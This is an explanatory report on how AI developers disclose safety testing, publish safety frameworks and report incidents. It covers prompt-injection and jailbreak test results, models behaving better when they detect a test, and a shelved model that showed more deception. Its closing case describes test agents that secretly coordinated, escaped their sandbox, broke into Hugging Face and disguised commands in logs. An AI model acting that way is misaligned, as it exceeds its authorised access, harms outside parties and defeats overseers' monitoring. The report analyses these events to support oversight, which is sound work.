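Developers mostly compare a model with its own predecessor. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, taken from real use and from people trying to break the model's safeguards, and refuses fewer harmless ones. Existing customers can use this comparison to decide whether to upgrade, but it doesn't show whether a rival's model would be safer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 supports its conclusions partly by comparison with Claude Fable 5, so readers also need the Fable 5 card.

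Cards can change after publication. Two days after releasing the Fable 5 card, Anthropic corrected figures that named the wrong model and added a credit for the Center for AI Safety's contribution, according to the change log in its *System Card* (2026). OpenAI revised the alignment section of its GPT-6 Astra card six days after publication. Anyone who quotes a card should note the date of the copy they used.

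The row on safeguards matters because tests with safeguards off estimate what a model could do for someone who had got around them, while tests with safeguards on estimate what an ordinary user could get. Anthropic sells the same model with two levels of protection, as Claude Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and as Claude Mythos 5.1. A result from one version may not hold for the other. In 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published safety results for its R1 model both with and without its filtering system. Both sets of results apply to real use, since anyone can download R1 and run it without the filter.

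#### Two results for prompt injection

The Fable 5 and Grok 4.1 cards both report how often prompt injections succeeded. Digital Applied (2026), an agency's summary of the Fable 5 card, gives a success rate of 0.41% for attacks on the model as a coding agent, with 200 attempts per scenario. xAI reported 5% for Grok 4.1 with reasoning turned on. These figures do not by themselves show that Fable 5 was twelve times as safe as Grok 4.1.

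Anthropic's attacks, however, were *adaptive*, meaning the attacker changed its approach after each failure. xAI used AgentDojo, a public set of tasks such as handling email, bank payments and travel bookings, with attacks written in advance. Adaptive attacks are normally harder to resist. A coding agent also reads different material from one that books flights.

The meaning of 0.41% also depends on what it counts. It could be the share of all attempts that succeeded. If the attempts were independent, an attacker with 200 tries would then succeed at least once with a probability of

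1 − (1 − 0.0041)^200 ≈ 0.56

or 56%. But if 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the same attacker would almost always fail. Real attempts aren't independent, so 56% is only a rough guide, but the two readings lead to opposite decisions about whether to let the agent read untrusted code.

Gray Swan's result for Nemotron shows the same effect. Faisal reports a 94.3% success rate with 15 attempts, which would be about 17% per attempt under the same assumption of independence. Nvidia could report either number in a card as the "attack success rate".

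#### When the model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. OpenAI uses the term *verbalized metagaming* for when a model writes, in its reasoning, about how it will be graded or rewarded. In the revised GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and tells readers to consider this result alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

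A model can detect a test without mentioning it, so counting the transcripts in which it does mention one gives only a minimum. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model mentioned it might be in a test in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. Anthropic's researchers then found internal patterns linked to detecting tests and suppressed them. Misaligned behaviour became somewhat more common, which suggests that some of the good results depended on the model detecting the test. This experiment requires access to the model's internals, so an outside tester usually has to rely on the developer's report or make the scenarios more realistic.

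### Outside testers

UK AISI often gets access to models before or around their release. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2 December 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the institute's most difficult simulated network. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), both models succeeded in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result is strong evidence of hacking ability, but it doesn't show that a customer could do the same with the safeguards on. The institute published these conditions, which is more than many developers disclose in their cards about their own tests.

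METR, an American nonprofit, is best known for measuring how long a task an AI agent can complete. It has also moved into broader assessments, including a *Frontier Risk Report* in May 2026. Its 2025 work on GPT-5 shows the terms on which outsiders get access. OpenAI let METR see the model's hidden reasoning, but METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR disclosed these terms itself, and a tester that refused them would have had less access to the model.

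Testers who use only public access don't need developers' permission, and they can run the same test on competing models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. FAR.AI tested all four models under identical conditions, so its results can be compared across developers, unlike the developers' own. It also proposed a minimum standard for safeguards, based only on defences that some developers already use.

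### Attempts to standardise reporting

In January 2026, NIST published a draft guide, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models. It covers choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results. A companion document on statistics, AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its likely accuracy on the wider set of questions the benchmark represents. The second is more uncertain, for the same reason that the billing company learns less from ten repeated scenarios than from 100 different ones. Both documents are voluntary.

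STREAM, a proposal by McCaslin and colleagues (2025), is more specific. It lists what a model report should disclose about each test, including how the test relates to a real threat, how the developer built and graded it, which version of the model was tested, and how people scored on the same questions. It starts with chemical and biological risks and includes a three-page template. Applying its approach to prompt injection would remove most of the doubt about the 0.41%, because the model card would have to explain how the developer calculated the score. STREAM doesn't rank developers, and they don't have to use it.

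The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose founders include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, proposed a common severity rating for jailbreaks in November 2026. It resembles CVSS, the scoring system for software vulnerabilities, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). The rating depends on how much capability an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use. Developers could use it to describe the same jailbreak in the same terms, but it applies to individual jailbreaks, so it wouldn't produce a score for a model.

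Two academic projects score disclosure itself. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in its December 2025 edition, checked 13 companies against 100 indicators:

| Company | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Writer | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| Amazon | 39 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Meta | 31 |
| Alibaba | 26 |
| Mistral | 18 |
| xAI | 14 |
| Midjourney | 14 |

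The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, though some of the fall may come from changes to the indicators. The index also covers topics such as training data and computing power, so IBM's score of 95 shows that it discloses a lot, not that its models are the safest or best tested. OpenAI publishes far more about dangerous capabilities than many companies above it in the table.

The AI Agent Index is more relevant to the billing company because it covers finished agents. Its 2025 edition, which Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, recorded 45 details about each of 30 agents and gave no overall score. The researchers found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Many of these agents run on models that have detailed system cards. But a card describes the model with the tools and instructions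 its developer chose. A billing agent has different ones, including a tool that issues credits, so the company has to test the model with those itself.

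## The safety frameworks of frontier AI developers

A system card reports how a model did in tests. A *safety framework* is the published policy in which a developer sets out in advance which results would make a model too dangerous to release. It lists the dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what the developer will do if it finds them.

These policies cover catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, not errors such as a wrong balance on an invoice. They can still affect the billing company, because a developer following them may delay its next model or sell it only to approved customers.

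### From a capability to a decision

For hacking, for example, the developer first describes how a model could contribute to a disaster, such as by helping a small group attack a power grid. It then sets a *capability threshold*, the level of skill at which this becomes a serious risk, and tests each new model against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must add safeguards, such as filters on requests or better protection against theft of the model. Designated people then decide whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back.

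Most thresholds require interpretation. For example, one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Careful testers could disagree about whether a model's help was significant.

Anthropic defines its threshold for automated AI research more quantitatively. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, so that two years of progress happen in one, and automation is a plausible reason. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9-fold in one year and 9 × 9 = 81-fold in two. Anthropic would therefore look for roughly an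 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold one. The company has revised this definition twice since February and admits that it has been hard to put into practice.

Tests rarely establish conclusively whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the research threshold then in force, but said that this took more subjective judgment than it would like. Weak tests can also miss what a model is able to do. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer.

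Developers therefore increasingly rely on written arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its case on misaligned models into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment, even though Claude is the model family being assessed. Readers can see which claim looks weakest, which they couldn't do with a single test score, but nobody outside the company can rule that an argument has failed.

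### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compared

Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its policy, from July, as current on 2 December. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, from April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by early December.

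| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Threshold wording | Varies by risk, such as significant help for people with basic training | "High" amplifies existing routes to severe harm; "Critical" opens new ones | Enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale, for misuse |
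| Safeguards required | Filters, access controls and security for weapons risks; published risk analysis for misalignment | Before release at High; during development as well at Critical | Security and release measures for each level |
| Internal use covered | Yes, if a model's risks go well beyond those already analysed | Yes, particularly at Critical | Yes, for large-scale use of models at the AI research levels |
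| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal safety councils |
| Changing the policy | Board approves after consulting the Trust; changes published by the day they take effect | Leadership approves on the advisory group's advice | Google expects its levels to evolve |

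The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of outsiders that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

The frameworks differ most in what each company promises to do if its safeguards aren't ready. Anthropic used to have the clearest rule. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The February 2026 rewrite dropped that general commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies don't.

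Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. The argument is sound for a single developer, but every developer can make it about the others, and if they all do, none will stop.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both limited to models that cross the automated research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors have contained the risk and it hasn't yet matched them. Anthropic concedes that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether either case applies, so these promises will probably rarely cause a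 delay.

In return, the rewrite added disclosure requirements. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Trust must approve the report. Outside review is required only if the Trust asks for it, or if a report both covers a model past the research threshold and leaves out important information.

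OpenAI's framework also lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first satisfy itself that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must disclose the change publicly.

In April, Google DeepMind added an earlier warning stage to its main thresholds, which are called Critical Capability Levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* introduces Tracked Capability Levels in some areas, which trigger a proportionate assessment and safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. The same update raised the security standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which is the second level of a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation, plus protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. Anthropic recommends a much stricter standard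 for the industry, roughly level 4, once models can help design novel biological weapons, but this is not a commitment like Google's.

### Other developers

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published frameworks, including Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. The descriptions below cover the 2025 versions, which some developers may have since replaced.

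Meta asked whether a model would *uniquely* enable a disaster. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes Meta's three risk levels. Meta could release a model at the moderate level, had to hold one back at the high level, and had to stop development at the critical level. If a rival's model already gives the same help, Meta's adds nothing unique, so the threshold rises as the industry's models improve.

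xAI used numbers. It aimed for its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests about weapons and cyberattacks, and to be dishonest in fewer than half the cases on a public honesty test. Outsiders can check figures like these more easily than a phrase such as "severe harm". But a model that lies 49% of the time on the test would pass, so a precise threshold isn't necessarily a strict one.

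Microsoft's framework covered weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, and Microsoft rated models from low to critical risk. Amazon's framework covered weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and Amazon said it wouldn't release a model above its thresholds without adequate safeguards. Both companies also sell other developers' models on their clouds, so an Amazon Bedrock customer who uses Claude depends mostly on Anthropic's framework.

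None of the twelve developers on METR's list is Chinese. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed general safety commitments through an industry association in December 2024. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that models shouldn't cross. The framework resembles the Western ones, but the companies that release China's most widely used models had not adopted it as their own policy by late 2025.

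### One hacking result, three policies

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for cyber capability, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating operations against reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) describes Critical as the ability to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

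*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, called the High threshold vague and the Critical threshold extremely high. It also pointed out that AI could massively increase what human hackers can do before it automates their work. A model could therefore be dangerous when skilled hackers use it, even if it can't replace them.

The extremely high threshold went unmet for about 16 months. OpenAI had rated its earlier models High (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold*). On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for the then-unreleased Astra. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. The GPT-6 Astra system card is dated 3 September. OpenAI also rates the later GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical.

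In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported that its results supported the Critical rating for both models. Both compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, low enough that an attacker could try many targets.

The institute's result falls a little short of OpenAI's definition, which refers to many well-protected systems, because the institute tested only one network, with no active defenders. The result still supports OpenAI's rating well because OpenAI had reached the same conclusion from separate evidence. On its own, it would not show how the models perform against a company whose security staff are watching.

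OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during the development of a model rated Critical, not just at release. But OpenAI can't know that a model is Critical until it has trained it far enough to test it, and by then part of the development is over. To address this, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In such a run, a model learns by trial and error, with rewards for success. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases like those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

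Google DeepMind would compare the same model with its Critical Capability Level for cyber, which depends on how much expected harm the model's help would add. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached an early alert level but not the critical level. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) again assesses the critical level for cyber, with a section on independent external testing. It also assesses the new tracked levels for weapons and loss of control, but has no tracked-level assessment for cyber.

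On 28 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) introduced a later model in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, describing it as Google's strongest, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity skills. Constantin (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* that Google gave it to cyber defenders first. Releasing a model in stages gives defenders time to find and fix flaws, whatever formal level the model has reached.

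The same hacking result would cross no threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because the policy has none for cyberattacks. Anthropic covers them in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with Californian law and which assesses cyber offence in tiers. Someone who read only the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy would wrongly conclude that Anthropic had no rules on hacking. Anthropic also gives Claude Fable extra cyber safeguards that Claude Mythos doesn't have.

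A customer can't translate "Critical" into the other companies' terms. OpenAI's word describes what a model can do, while Google's level also depends on how much harm would follow, and therefore on the state of the world's defences. If most companies fixed their software next year, the same model could still be Critical at OpenAI but fall below Google's level.

### Decisions to pause, delay and withhold

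OpenAI made its first large changes after the July incident in which agents in one of its own cyber tests broke into Hugging Face. It tightened its isolation of models, network access and permissions, and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The new monitoring takes about 20% more computing power, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. If that applied to a training run that would otherwise cost $500 million in computing, the monitoring would add about $100 million, which a competitor could save by skipping it.

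In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model had shown more deception and more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

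This is good evidence that test results can stop a release at OpenAI. It is weaker evidence for the published framework, because deception isn't one of its three tracked categories. The model failed an unpublished company standard, so outsiders can't tell how far it fell short or whether a rival's model would have passed.

Anthropic has also paused training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported a pause of several weeks in training unreleased models after two incidents that came to light in late July, one involving unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced further steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse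 filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the delay. The Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require it either, though the policy lets the company pause whenever it sees fit. The effect may be small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is much shorter than the six-week delay, probably in part because smaller-scale research continues during those weeks. The release pause may matter more to customers, since it has no fixed end date.

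Anthropic plans to have a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The policy may provide a published rule for such decisions.

The US government has also held back models. Fortune (2026) reported that its export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Fortune described the government as acting with few rules and little transparency. A company that depends on one model needs a tested fallback, because neither the developer's framework nor the model's release date guarantees access.

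### What the law makes binding

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of *general-purpose* AI models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of models with *systemic risk* must also assess and reduce serious risks, test their models and protect them from theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has systemic risk.

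The code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how to do this. Developers who follow its safety and security chapter write a framework that defines risk levels in advance and sets criteria for when a risk is acceptable. The framework must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers also send the Commission a report on each model. METR (2025) published a free example of a framework, based mainly on this chapter, that smaller developers can use to see how the parts relate.

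Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's list of signatories that year. The duties still apply to developers that refuse, so Meta has to show by other means that it meets them. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with the same maximum fines as for the Act's logging duties. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

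California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to report on each new frontier model when they release it. Anthropic summarised the bill as making companies publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks, with fines if they break them. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Lawfare notes that both laws limit such duties to companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more.

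Neither state tells a developer where to set its thresholds. A company can be fined for breaking its own rule, but it can also write a weaker rule. In California, it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The risk of a fine could discourage precise promises, because vague ones are harder to break.

Developers have also written separate documents for these laws. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major company to publish one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it needs for the EU code. When OpenAI released the document in May 2026, it said that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. California therefore probably cannot use the framework duty to enforce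 a promise that appears only in the better-known Preparedness Framework or Responsible Scaling Policy.

Definitions of catastrophe also differ. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals and killed 200 people would be catastrophic under SB 53 but too small for OpenAI's definition. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense and leaves legal definitions to its compliance documents.

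### Outside ratings of the frameworks

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, it used public documents and companies' survey answers to collect evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Eight independent experts then graded the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek received a D, and Alibaba Cloud a D-minus.

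The grades reflect the experts' views of what a company should do, so a panel that worried less about extinction would probably have graded more generously. They also predate Anthropic's rewrite, Google's new tracked levels and OpenAI's Critical rating. The grades are of little use for choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI today, though the gap between the top three and the others was large.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks, based only on the documents, against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so a developer could improve a great deal using existing practices. Almost none of the companies gave a numerical limit for the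 risk they would accept or stated which capabilities would make them pause development.

Scores like these measure what a company has written down, so a well-written framework would score highly even if the company ignored it. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra wouldn't have raised its score, because no published threshold was involved.

### Company thresholds or common ones

Developers that set their own thresholds can change them quickly. Anthropic has published five versions of its policy in 2026, one of which narrowed the threshold for novel biological weapons to fit the actual danger better. A formal European standard takes years to develop, and a threshold written into one in 2024 might have relied on tests that models now pass easily. Anthropic's experience also suggests that detailed lists of safeguards become outdated. It used to specify the exact safeguards for each future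 level but found this too rigid, so it now sets out what a developer would have to argue about its safeguards and which attackers they would have to stop.

Companies also know things about their models that outsiders don't, and different policies let the industry try different ideas. For example, Google's tracked levels and Anthropic's Risk Reports are both recent, and other developers can copy whichever works better.

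But flexibility also lets a company loosen its own rule when the rule is inconvenient. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months in the next version of its policy. Anthropic disclosed the delay itself and said that more time gave better tests, which is plausible, but it was still extending a deadline it had missed.

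Competition adds to this, because a developer that sets a low threshold bears the burden of its safeguards alone while everyone shares the benefit. Anthropic concludes in its own policy that it would be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety case and whether it is good enough. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed legal duties for all the largest developers. These would cover four risks, including offensive cyber operations, for which its own scaling policy has no threshold. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for harmonised frameworks across the leading companies. Amodei's November essay goes further and proposes legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself.

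Companies that ask for common rules may have mixed motives, since the largest can most easily afford to comply. According to Lawfare, startups dispute that the revenue thresholds in state laws protect them. These concerns are a reason to be careful about who has to follow common rules, but they don't rebut the argument about competition between the largest developers.

Common thresholds would work best for the parts that don't depend on a company's methods. Regulators could define a few levels of cyber capability by what a model achieves, such as compromising a defended network of a given difficulty, at a given cost and without human help. The UK AI Security Institute already runs such tests on several companies' models. Developers could then choose their own safeguards, as long as they showed that these held up against outside testers. The levels would need updating at least every few months,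 judging by how quickly models went from never compromising the institute's hardest network to compromising it every time. A government testing institute could probably update them that often, but a formal standards committee could not.

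## How incidents are reported

Incident reports cover what an AI system has already done, unlike safety frameworks, which cover what a model might do. Laws in the EU, California and New York require some of these reports but define incidents narrowly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers, and California's emergency office concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report it.

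### From a log to a report

Suppose the billing company detects the mistake when the customer with the March invoice complains that she doesn't owe €480. An engineer then preserves the evidence by copying the trace, the old invoice and the agent's instructions to storage that the 30-day deletion rule doesn't cover. Someone classifies the mistake by comparing the harm with the definitions in the law. The company then notifies everyone it has to, which here is probably only the customer. It may also publish an account so that other companies can avoid the same mistake.

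If an AI agent tells a customer the wrong balance, the error probably doesn't meet any legal definition of a reportable AI incident, but laws that don't mention AI can still apply. If the agent had shown the customer someone else's address and debts, the GDPR would normally require the company to tell the data protection authority within 72 hours.

Evidence can disappear while people argue about how serious an incident is, so they need to preserve it early. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, after a serious incident with a high-risk system, the provider must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later search for causes. If the billing company's engineers cleared the invoice cache without keeping a copy, nobody could reproduce the error.

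### Definitions and deadlines

The next table compares the four main sets of rules. *Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model.

| Rules | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority | Not required |
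| EU code of practice, for models with systemic risk | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for cybersecurity; 10 for a death; 15 for other harms | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not required |
| California, SB 53 | Theft of or tampering with weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to get around controls | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, an authority such as the police | Anonymised yearly summaries from January 2027 |
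| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Close to California's definition | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Developers need not publish their reports |

The law firm O'Melveny lists California's four types of incident. Deception by a model counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The legal database Counsel Stack reproduces the part of the law that sets the 15-day reporting deadline. Article 73 of the EU AI Act will probably have little practical effect before December 2027, when the rules for the first high-risk systems start to apply.

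The EU code includes the most follow-up. After the first report, a developer sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. New York's form has four items, according to the insurance publisher IRMI: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. California's form has the same four. A developer could complete either form without stating how many people the incident affected.

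All these deadlines start when a company learns of an incident or reaches a conclusion about it, not when the incident happens. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a memo in which New York's governor says the 72 hours start at the developer's "determination" that a critical safety incident has occurred. New York's deadline is shorter than California's, but a developer that takes three weeks to reach a determination could still report on time.

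### The Hugging Face break-in

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, on a benchmark called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, and some of their tasks were impossible. Agents found a way to leave each other messages, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find material about the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

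Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks, as OpenAI's technical report acknowledges:

| Date | What people noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
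| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator access to an internal service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Another alert pointed to ExploitGym | OpenAI began stopping the tests and investigating |

On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of the same credentials after the attack and had seen the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Neither company had been able to make the connection from its own logs. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, two days after the last alert and 24 days after the one in June.

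OpenAI has since changed its escalation rules. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. A similar rule for the 27 June alert might have stopped the test two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI also believes its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI revised the monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

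#### The records METR used

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. METR traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated from this that it had records of a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board for the main week.

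OpenAI selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they over-represented agents that joined the attack. METR noted this limitation, and OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts based on a broader search for agents that had used the board. These gave METR a better picture of how the agents came to cooperate, and it revised its report substantially.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had disguised at least one command so that the log showed a different one. The cases METR found were small experiments. It saw no successful attempt to erase past records, but couldn't rule one out. These cases are a practical reason to keep logs where agents can't edit them.

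The transcripts were also too long for people to read in full, so METR relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to search and summarise them. METR warns that these agents made mistakes its staff did not catch for some time. The report's counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than its explanations of why the agents in the attack acted as they did.

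OpenAI also limited what METR could investigate. METR agreed to seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. The questions didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its own investigation, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and said the report mentioned any important removals. But it also acknowledged weighing the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. Outsiders have to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of the missed warnings.

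#### Who was told, and whether the law required it

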